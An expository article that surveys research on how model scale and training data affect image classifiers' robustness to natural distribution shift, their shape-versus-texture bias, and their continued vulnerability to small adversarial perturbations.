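# Why larger models get better at natural distribution shift and more human-like in their errors but stay easy to fool with adversarial perturbations

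## The two kinds of robustness and the claim about scale

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs differ from its training data. Researchers measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can collect many unfamiliar inputs and count the model's errors, or they can take an input the model gets right and search for a small change that makes it wrong. Large recent vision models do much better than their predecessors on the first test, but without special training they still do badly on the second. How real this contrast is depends on what each test measures and on what "larger" means.

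### Classifiers, pretraining and scale

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as an array of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. Classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million training images and a separate test set. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, which comes to 150,528 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

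Most large models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns general-purpose features from a very large collection of images. Its developers then adapt it to a particular task, either by fine-tuning, which continues training on the new task's data, or by fitting a linear probe, a simple final layer on top of frozen parameters. For example, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, a model with about 22 billion parameters. It made roughly three passes over 4 billion images with semi-automatic labels before its developers fitted a linear probe for ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

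"Scale" can mean model size (the number of parameters), the amount of training data, or training compute (the total arithmetic used in training, which grows with both). The three tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a change in robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found a correlation of 0.59 between dataset size and model size.

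When researchers test model size separately from other factors, larger models are not always more robust. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests model size alone on ordinary classifiers. Enlarging the model had no effect on accuracy under shift on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. On the satellite images of FMoW, going from 50 to 101 layers helped, but further increases did not. The benefit of a larger model can also depend on the data. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compares vision transformers (the architecture ViT-22B uses) with older convolutional networks. When the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, enlarging the transformers mostly improved robustness no more than enlarging the convolutional networks did, because the dataset was too small for the transformers'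 advantage to show.

More data can mean more examples of the same kind or examples of different kinds. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as a thirty-second of the full set. Models trained on larger subsets were more accurate, but no more robust than their accuracy predicted. Most of the models that were more robust than predicted had trained on much larger datasets from other sources. "Broad pretraining" therefore means training on large, varied data from many sources, not just on more data from one source.

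### Average case and worst case

Let D be a distribution over pairs (x, y) of an image and its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss. Average-case error is an expectation:

average-case error = E[ L(f(x), y) ], for (x, y) a random draw from D

For the worst case, an attacker may add a perturbation δ to each image, up to a limit ε on its size, and picks the most damaging one:

worst-case error = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ], for (x, y) a random draw from D

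*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the second formula the standard object of study. Both formulas are easier to read with the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses this loss in its definitions. Average-case error is then the probability that the model gets a random image wrong. Worst-case error is the probability that the model gets at least one image within distance ε of a random image wrong, and worst-case accuracy is one minus that.

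The expectation is outermost in both formulas, so "worst case" refers only to the perturbation, and the images are still a random sample. Because the attacker may choose to do nothing (δ = 0), worst-case error can never be lower than average-case error on the same images. But it can be much higher. A model could get 99 percent of photographs right and have a worst-case accuracy of zero if a misclassified point lay close to every one of them. Schmidt and colleagues note that adversarial examples are compatible with good ordinary generalization as long as they have very little probability under D.

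People use "average case" loosely for two quantities, which *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) writes out separately: the average loss on clean data and the average loss when each input is randomly perturbed. Both are average-case errors in the sense above, and neither involves a maximum. They differ only in the distribution D, which covers clean inputs in the first case and perturbed inputs, such as noisy photographs, in the second.

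Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Attacks search for it, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

### What a budget of 4/255 allows

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Its meaning depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of δ. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single number in the image.

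A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most four steps on the original scale, so a pixel with the values (120, 87, 200) can end up anywhere between (116, 83, 196) and (124, 91, 204). Four steps is about 1.6 percent of the full range, and a person looking at the original and altered pictures would be unlikely to notice the difference. But the attacker can change all the values at once and choose the direction for each.

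The effect of a small perturbation depends heavily on the direction in which each input value changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) analyzes a classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes move the total the same way, and the shift grows in proportion to the number of values. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel. With 150,528 weights of equal size, the chosen directions shift the total about 388 times as much as random ones typically do (388 is roughly the square root of 150,528), even though both perturbations are the same size in the ℓ∞ norm.

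The same budget allows a different perturbation under the ℓ2 norm, which measures ordinary straight-line distance. Changing every value of this photograph by the full 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. Taori and colleagues use ℓ2 budgets that include 0.5, which allows a change of only about a third of a 1/255 step per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, or half the full range if the attacker changes a single value. Worst-case accuracies therefore can't be compared unless their norms and budgets are reported.

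### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the class predicted by GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, with a perturbation the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that researchers had been fooling simple spam filters with small edits since 2004, and discovered in 2013–14 that imperceptible changes also fool deep networks for recognising objects.

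The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the training images to increase the model's loss and then trains on the result. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the parameters to lower the loss at that δ. Training alternates between the two.

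In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gives almost no protection against adversarial perturbations. They used handwritten digits and a generous ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. A network with ordinary training got 89.4 percent of the adversarial examples wrong, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9 percent. A control network, trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, still got 86.2 percent wrong. The 17.9 percent overstates how well adversarial training works, because the digits are a very easy dataset and the attack was a single-step method that later work replaced with stronger ones. The random-noise result still holds, since a stronger attack could only have raised the control network's error.

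### Natural shift, synthetic corruption, adversarial perturbation

Test inputs can differ from training inputs in at least three ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Natural distribution shift arises without anyone trying to fool the model. Taori and colleagues use the term only for test sets of unmodified images. Their examples include ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

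In synthetic corruption, a program degrades existing images in a fixed way, regardless of which model will see them. The best-known test is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption, spanning noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, to the ImageNet test images at five severities each. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that the benchmark measures average-case performance, as opposed to worst-case performance under perturbations tailored to the classifier.

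An adversarial perturbation is also synthetic, but the attacker computes it against a particular model or a stand-in for one.

Some tests are borderline. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that its makers kept because one particular network had misclassified them. This is called adversarial filtering, but the makers did not alter the images, so the set belongs with natural shift. Some video tests come closer to adversarial testing by scoring each classifier on whichever of several neighbouring frames it handles worst, which is a small worst-case search over natural images.

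The distinctions matter because performance on one kind is a poor guide to performance on another. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and, after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, compared their robustness to synthetic changes with their robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Researchers still often use corruptions in place of natural test sets, which are costly to build, according to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021). *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) gives a reason to be cautious about this substitution, since pretraining on images paired with text appeared to help on natural shifts but did not reliably help on artificial ones.

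Much of the evidence comparing models with people comes from the second kind. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), the largest laboratory comparison of its time, reports 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 test sets. Twelve of the sets are graded degradations such as noise and blur. The other five are sketches, edge-filtered images, silhouettes, images with conflicting shape and texture, and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. Only the sketches come close to natural shift in the sense above. The study found that the best models match or beat people on most of these sets. That result is about distortions, but people sometimes cite it as if it were about unfamiliar photographs.

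The opposite confusion also occurs. Zimmerli and colleagues report that "adversarial robustness" improves with scale. In their results, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors falls by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Their attacks are random perturbations, coloured masks, object manipulations, ImageNet-C, and a set of artistic renditions. None of these uses the model's gradients, and the researchers deliberately put no limit on the size of the change. By the definitions here, these are average-case results under heavy distortion, and they leave open how scale affects worst-case accuracy when perturbations are limited to a small fixed size.

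### The claim

With the terms in place, the claim about scale comes to three premises and an inference.

1. Accuracy on naturally shifted images rises as models and their training data grow.
2. The models' behaviour also becomes more like people's: they rely more on shape, and their errors fall somewhat more often on the images that people get wrong.
3. Worst-case accuracy at a fixed small budget stays roughly flat, unless training itself includes adversarial examples.

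Therefore average-case and worst-case properties scale differently, and progress on the first is no evidence of progress on the second.

Each premise has solid evidence behind it but also a difficulty. For the first, Djolonga and colleagues report that ObjectNet accuracy rises from 46.0 to 74.3 percent between the smallest model in their comparison and ViT-22B. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet also rises, from 80.2 to 89.5 percent, so it is unclear how much of the ObjectNet gain comes from robustness and how much from a better classifier overall.

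The second premise, that larger models make more human-like errors, combines two measurements that can change independently. One is how often a model goes by shape rather than texture when an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another. ViT-22B chose the shape in 87 percent of the cases where it gave either answer, a record at the time. The other is how often a model agrees with people on individual images. Geirhos and colleagues find that this agreement often improves with much more training data, but that a substantial gap remains.

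On the third point, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) plots accuracy against a growing perturbation budget. For models with ordinary training, the curves lie close together regardless of model size. With adversarial training, larger models generally do better. This is why the premise includes "unless", since the results are flat across model sizes only under ordinary training. Even there, if a budget is large enough to bring every model's accuracy close to zero, the results will look flat even if larger models are somewhat harder to fool at smaller budgets.

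The inference needs the first and third premises to hold for the same models, growing along the same axis. It would not be enough for one study to find that natural robustness rises with broader data and another to find that adversarial robustness stays flat with more parameters. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) come closer to the right design. They attack Whisper, a family of speech recognition models already known to handle unfamiliar recordings and random noise well, and conclude that its massive and diverse training data did not make it robust to adversarial noise.

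Strictly, the inference does not need the second premise, but that premise is why the conclusion is puzzling. Changes this small do not fool human vision, so we might expect a model that comes to see more as people do to be harder to fool with them. The premises rest on different experiments, and each has to be tested before the inference can be.

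## Accuracy on naturally shifted images

Large models trained on web data recognise far more unfamiliar photographs, sketches and paintings than the best models of 2019 did, and nobody disputes this gain in accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the models have become more robust, because they also recognise more ordinary photographs, and because the web data they trained on contains many sketches and paintings.

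### Five test sets

Most of the evidence comes from five image collections whose categories overlap with ImageNet's, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it.

| Test set | Contents | What shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's own procedure | Small details of collection and labelling |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of real objects, with 113 categories in common with ImageNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
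| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, patterns and other renditions of 200 categories | Medium and style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of ImageNet categories | Colour and fine texture disappear |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs in 200 categories that one network misclassified | Difficulty, by selection |

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of these. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet test images for years, and one worry was that they had gradually tuned their models to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) rebuilt the test set as faithfully as possible, and accuracy fell by a surprising 11 to 14 percentage points. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Tuning to the old images would have made gains on the new set smaller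 than those on the old one. The paper concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models could not handle even that small difference. By contrast, Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on the two sets.

ImageNet-A needs separate handling because its images were chosen by adversarial filtering against ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, so models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. For stronger models, Taori and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. A steep rise in ImageNet-A accuracy therefore reflects how the images were chosen as much as it reflects better models.

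### Accuracy on the line

Suppose we plot each model as a point, with its accuracy on the standard test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a shifted set on the vertical axis. For many shifts, the points fall close to a line, even though nothing in theory forces two models with equal standard accuracy to do equally well on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to find out how general this pattern is. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a straight line accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation.

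The plotted points fall closest to a straight line when researchers replace each accuracy p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), or a similar function. They do this because a gain of one percentage point removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves the errors, while going from 60 to 61 percent removes only 2.5 percent of them.

Miller and colleagues also looked at what moves a model along the line. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they varied model size, training algorithm and training length, and trained on random samples of 1 to 80 percent of the data. All of these changed accuracy, but none moved a model off the line. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods that predate deep learning fell on it.

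The pattern has exceptions. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, models that were 95 percent accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on slides from a new one. Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also breaks the pattern. On a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch. But for the five ImageNet test sets, the line is regular enough to serve as a baseline, although it has a kink for ImageNet-A.

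Taori and colleagues built their measure of robustness on this. They define effective robustness as the accuracy a model has on shifted data beyond what the line predicts:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here logit(x) is the log-odds of x, expit turns log-odds back into an accuracy, and w and b come from fitting the line to ordinary ImageNet models.

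OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text. Djolonga and colleagues list its accuracy as 76.2 percent on ImageNet and 70.1 percent on ImageNetV2. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, put the usual loss for ImageNet-trained models at about 12 points, so a model of that kind with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 64.2 percent on ImageNetV2. CLIP's effective robustness is the difference between its actual score and this expected score, 70.1 − 64.2, or about 6 points. CLIP therefore avoids roughly half the usual loss.

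A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily the better choice. Taori and colleagues compare a hypothetical model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent on shifted images with one whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76 percent. The first is more robust because its accuracy falls less, but the second still classifies more of the shifted images correctly.

### What the 22-billion-parameter model gained

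Djolonga and colleagues compared ViT-22B with smaller vision transformers by fitting a linear probe to each. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in percent:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 80.2 | 69.6 | 46.0 | 75.0 | 31.2 |
| B/16 | 84.2 | 75.1 | 56.0 | 82.5 | 52.7 |
| L/16 | 86.7 | 78.6 | 63.8 | 89.9 | 68.0 |
| G/14 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 78.8 |
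| e/14 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 94.3 | 81.6 |
| ViT-22B | 89.5 | 83.2 | 74.3 | 94.3 | 83.8 |

The models in the table differ in more than parameter count, so the gains from row to row may not come from size alone. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes each one as a unit. The letter in a model's name stands for its size, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. B/32 and B/16 are the same size, but B/32 divides an image into 49 patches and B/16 divides it into 196 smaller ones. B/16 scores 10 points higher on ObjectNet, which is about a third of the total gain from B/32 to ViT-22B. On ImageNet-A, the gain from B/32 to B/16 is two-fifths of the total. The models also differed in their pretraining.

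The last three rows compare size more fairly, since all three models use 14-pixel patches. ViT-22B has about twelve times as many parameters as G/14 (21.7 billion versus 1.8 billion), and its accuracy is 0.5 points higher on ImageNet, 1.8 points higher on ImageNetV2 and 4.8 points higher on ObjectNet. So size probably helps, but much less than it appears to in the full table.

Almost none of this improvement on ImageNetV2 is robustness. B/32's odds of a correct answer there are 0.56 times its odds on ImageNet, and ViT-22B's are 0.58 times. Across the whole table, the accuracy gap between the two datasets shrinks from 10.6 to 6.4 percentage points but stays practically the same on the log-odds scale. Djolonga and colleagues likewise write that, for their models in general, accuracy on shifted data grows in line with accuracy on ImageNet.

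ObjectNet looks different near the top of the table, where accuracy rises by almost three points from e/14 to ViT-22B, while ImageNet accuracy rises by only a quarter of a point. The larger model may be more robust because of its size, or ImageNet may no longer be a good measure of improvement, since some of the errors that remain at 89 percent accuracy are probably mistakes in ImageNet's own labels. In that case, a model's scores could keep rising on harder test sets after its ImageNet score had levelled off.

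### CLIP, and the cost of fitting to ImageNet

CLIP learned from pairs of images and text by picking out which of 32,768 candidate texts belonged to each image. To use CLIP as a classifier, researchers write a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and take the one the model rates as the best match for the image. They call this zero-shot classification because it uses none of ImageNet's labelled training images.

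In *CLIP*, the post that introduced the model, OpenAI reported that CLIP closed the robustness gap by up to 75 percent while matching ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. For ImageNetV2, the worked example above shows about half the gap closed. OpenAI conjectured that ordinary models do well on benchmarks partly by "cheating", like a student who passes an exam by studying only past papers. To test this, its researchers fitted a linear classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 percent, but average accuracy on seven other datasets chosen to measure robustness did not rise.

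Fine-tuning the whole network has a similar effect. When Djolonga and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ImageNet, accuracy rose on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but more on ImageNet, so effective robustness fell. They report that fine-tuning e/14 at a higher image resolution raised its accuracy from 89.3 to 90.9 percent on ImageNet but only from 71.5 to 72.0 percent on ObjectNet. Moving up to ViT-22B had instead added little on ImageNet and much more on ObjectNet.

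Djolonga and colleagues also froze ViT-22B and trained a text network to match its features, which allowed zero-shot classification in the manner of CLIP. This version scored 85.9 percent on ImageNet, 3.6 points below the linear probe, but 87.6 percent on ObjectNet, 13.3 points above it. The zero-shot version also used larger images, and its text network was trained on an additional web dataset, so these differences may account for some of the gap. Still, both versions used the same image features, and a 13-point difference suggests that much of a model's reported robustness depends on the last step of adapting it.

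Some of the robustness lost in fine-tuning is avoidable. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP-style models on 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Measured against the ImageNet line, these models averaged 6.0 points of effective robustness across four shifted test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered this to −1.3, while averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models raised it to 8.3.

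### Size, amount or breadth

CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways, and almost any of them could have made it more robust. Fang and colleagues report that OpenAI had already checked size, an early candidate, and that neither size nor architecture affected how robust the CLIP models were.

The amount of data is also a poor explanation, at least when the extra data are similar to the existing data. Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet and on versions with as few as 125 of its 1,000 categories. Both changes affected accuracy but not effective robustness. Among the published models they tested, one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2, while another trained on about 11,000 ImageNet categories had 2.1. Taori and colleagues point out that the subset experiments only cover datasets smaller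 than ImageNet, and that extra data might start to matter once accuracy on the original distribution is close to its ceiling.

Fang and colleagues tried to separate the remaining candidates, which included the captions. No existing set of images had both captions and category labels, so they traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to the photo site Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. They then trained a CLIP-style model on the images with their captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their labels. The CLIP-style model stayed roughly on the ImageNet line, though it should have risen above it if learning from language made models robust.

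They also ran the reverse comparison, training without a language model on 15 million captioned Flickr images from a collection called YFCC. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on category labels found by searching the captions for category names. The resulting classifier performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same images. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness almost exclusively. Captions matter only indirectly, by making it practical to train on very varied images without having to label them.

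The caption experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem. The best CLIP-style model trained on the recovered captions reached only 31.5 percent on ImageNet and 2.7 percent on ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracies this low leave little room for differences between models, and the experiment would not have detected an advantage that appears only in stronger models. The comparison on YFCC is more persuasive because it used far more images.

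To find out which training distributions make models more robust, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six web sources: YFCC, LAION, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and a set of captioned images from assorted web pages. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. The Wikipedia data, though curated with some care, had no general advantage over barely filtered data. On ImageNetV2, where style and viewpoint change little, models from all six sources fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

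When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on half YFCC and half LAION images, the models fell between the lines for the two sources, and they stayed there when the researchers doubled the total to 30 million images. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave the same result. Adding a second source to a good one can therefore reduce effective robustness on a given shift, even though it makes the training data more varied.

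These results fit a simple account in which each source helps with the shifts whose images resemble its own. They fit less well with the idea that variety in itself makes models robust by teaching them to ignore irrelevant differences, because a mixture should then do at least as well as the better of its two sources. Nguyen and colleagues used small models and at most 15 million images in most experiments, so mixtures may behave differently at the scale of today's training sets. But their results raise the possibility that all of CLIP's gains come from training images that resemble the test images, and two later studies investigated this in different ways.

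### The choice of reference test

Shi and colleagues argue that CLIP's advantage comes largely from how researchers measure it. Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted images with its accuracy on ImageNet. For a model trained on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy measures performance on the kind of data it was trained on. CLIP was trained on data from the web, so ImageNet is already a slight shift for it. Its ImageNet accuracy therefore understates its capability, the line predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted images, and researchers count the difference as robustness.

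If this is right, changing the reference should reverse which group of models looks more robust. Shi and colleagues found this reversal when they compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the reference, most YFCC models lie above the ImageNet models' line, so they look more robust. When the reference is instead built from held-out YFCC images, most ImageNet models lie above the YFCC models' line.

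Their remedy is to use both references at once. The line becomes a plane that predicts shifted accuracy from two standard accuracies, x on ImageNet and y on the other test set:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Measured against the plane, the average effective robustness of the LAION models falls from 5.96 points to 0.00, and that of the YFCC models falls from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also gives much more accurate predictions. For the models in the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explains 22 percent of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the two accuracies together explain 98 percent.

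There are two reasons to be cautious about the zero. First, the plane was fitted partly to the LAION models themselves. Second, those models differ from the ImageNet models in their accuracy on LAION images, so a regression that takes this accuracy as an input can fit most differences between the two groups, whatever the cause. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this by applying the plane to publicly available LAION models that were not used in the fit. The average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

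The other reason is that the LAION reference probably includes some drawings and paintings, since it comes from a collection that has many of them. Adjusting for accuracy on LAION would then partly mean adjusting for accuracy on renditions, which is what ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test.

The result shows that CLIP's accuracy on shifted images is about what one would expect from how well it has learned its own training distribution, with no extra robustness left to explain. The plane does not change the fact that CLIP gets many more shifted images right than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The method also requires a test set drawn from the training data, so no one can apply it to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private.

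### Training without drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) changed the training data but kept the same measure. ImageNet-Sketch tests whether an ImageNet model, trained almost entirely on photographs, can recognise drawings. Web training data includes millions of drawings, so a model trained on it could score high on ImageNet-Sketch for that reason alone.

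Earlier work seemed to rule this out, because CLIP still did well after researchers retrained it on a version of LAION without the images that closely resembled test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that this pruning removes near-copies but leaves other images in the same style, so a training set can lack every sketch of a dog that appears in the test and still contain thousands of other sketches of dogs. They found that at least 6.4 percent of the images left after pruning were renditions.

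To remove the style itself, they labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on whether fine texture survived. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and set the thresholds so that 98 percent of the images accepted into a class belonged there. From about 200 million LAION images, the classifiers picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. By the same standard, the classifiers classified 0.4 percent of ImageNet's training set as renditions, compared with 7.9 percent of LAION.

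They then trained CLIP from scratch on natural images only and compared it with CLIP trained on equally large random samples of LAION. The two did equally well on natural test sets, but on most rendition test sets the model trained without drawings was only about 0.4 times as accurate as the other. This ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing drawings.

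Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed the same thing with a substitution experiment that leaves less room for other explanations. They replaced 13 million of the 57 million natural training images with renditions. Average accuracy on renditions rose from 17.8 to 40.8 percent, on test sets they had cleaned of images in the wrong style, while accuracy on natural images fell from 39.7 to 39.0 percent. The model trained only on natural images kept CLIP's usual advantage in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but its effective robustness on sketches and renditions dropped towards that of ImageNet models.

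The models learned something about drawings from photographs. Those that started with more natural images needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The 17.8 percent accuracy is also well above chance, though it may slightly overstate what the model learned from photographs, because at 98 percent precision, about a million of the 57 million "natural" images could be something else.

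These models were small by current standards, with accuracies around 40 percent, and a much larger model might learn more from photographs alone. The ratio held steady over a fourteenfold increase in data, which counts against this possibility, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a single model size, so they did not test whether the ratio also holds steady as the number of parameters grows.

### How much is coverage

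Most of these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) have since raised the same concern about coverage for synthetic benchmarks. In *LAION-C*, they searched LAION for the kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression used in ImageNet-C and easily found examples of each. They argue that a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar distortions.

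They responded by designing six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another slices it into bent vertical lines, and a third lays a checkerboard of light and dark squares over it. The other three cover it with stickers, cover it with geometric shapes, or break it up with shifted strips and colours. Each comes in five strengths. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online, so these distortions are not entirely unseen, but the distorted images are considerably further from LAION than ImageNet-C images are, as measured by the features a CLIP model extracts.

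Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people on a task with 16 broad categories. The best model far outperformed the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. They were about level on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Picking the best of 58 models for each condition favours the models somewhat, and people had only 2.5 seconds to view each picture. Even so, people had been well ahead on tests of this type only a few years earlier. These distortions are synthetic rather than natural shifts, but they bear on the coverage objection, because coverage can explain little of a high score on images that hardly occur in the training data.

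One experiment by Li and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how well a model can do without coverage. They measured the accuracy of a large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion LAION images, before and after fine-tuning on the six distortions. Its average accuracy was 57 percent before and 88 percent after, so without practice on these distortions it reached about two-thirds of its fine-tuned accuracy. That share ranged from 90 percent for the checkerboard to just over a third for the stickers.

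The substitution experiment with drawings gives a comparable number. CLIP reached 40.8 percent accuracy with renditions in its training data. When trained on photographs alone, it reached 17.8 percent, or about 44 percent of that accuracy. The tasks and models are too different for the gap between 44 percent and two-thirds to mean much. Both experiments suggest that web-trained models generalise to kinds of image they have rarely or never seen, and that familiarity with a kind of image adds a large share of their accuracy on it. For sketches and paintings, where CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models is largest, familiarity accounts for more than half of the accuracy.

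The source of CLIP's advantage is less certain for new photographs. Removing drawings from the training data did not lower CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, so its advantage there comes from something else. CLIP may have learned to handle unusual angles and backgrounds in general, or its web training data may already include enough similar photographs, such as chairs lying on their sides. To tell which, researchers would have to filter the training photographs by viewpoint and background, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered images by style.

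The premise therefore holds for accuracy, but only in a narrower form for effective robustness. Adding parameters, or more images of the same kind, mainly moves a model up the line that ordinary models follow. Gains beyond that line come mostly from the content of the training images, and they shrink or disappear when the reference test comes from the same source as the training data. A comparison with adversarial robustness has to separate the effects of model size and broader data, because they improve models in different ways.

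## Whether models classify by shape or by texture

A model can recognise more pictures without recognising them the way people do. The best-known test of this difference uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counts how often people or models name each. People nearly always name the shape. The standard networks of 2018 usually named the texture, but some of the largest models since then have closed most of the gap with people. Researchers disagree about what causes this change and what the test measures.

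### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made these cue-conflict images by style transfer. A program adjusts an image until a neural network's responses to it match those to one picture's content (what is where) and another picture's style (which small patterns occur together, wherever they are). Combining the content of a cat photograph with the style of a close-up of elephant skin gives an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's surface. A standard ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71 percent probability of being a tabby cat, but gave the hybrid a 64 percent probability of being an Indian elephant.

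The study used 16 everyday categories, with ten object photographs and three textures for each, and kept only pictures that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified correctly. The texture was usually a patch of skin or fur for animals, and often showed many of the same object side by side, such as bottles, for manufactured objects. Style transfer combined the photographs and textures into 1,280 hybrid images. Participants read that there was no right or wrong answer, then saw each hybrid for 300 milliseconds and clicked one of 16 icons.

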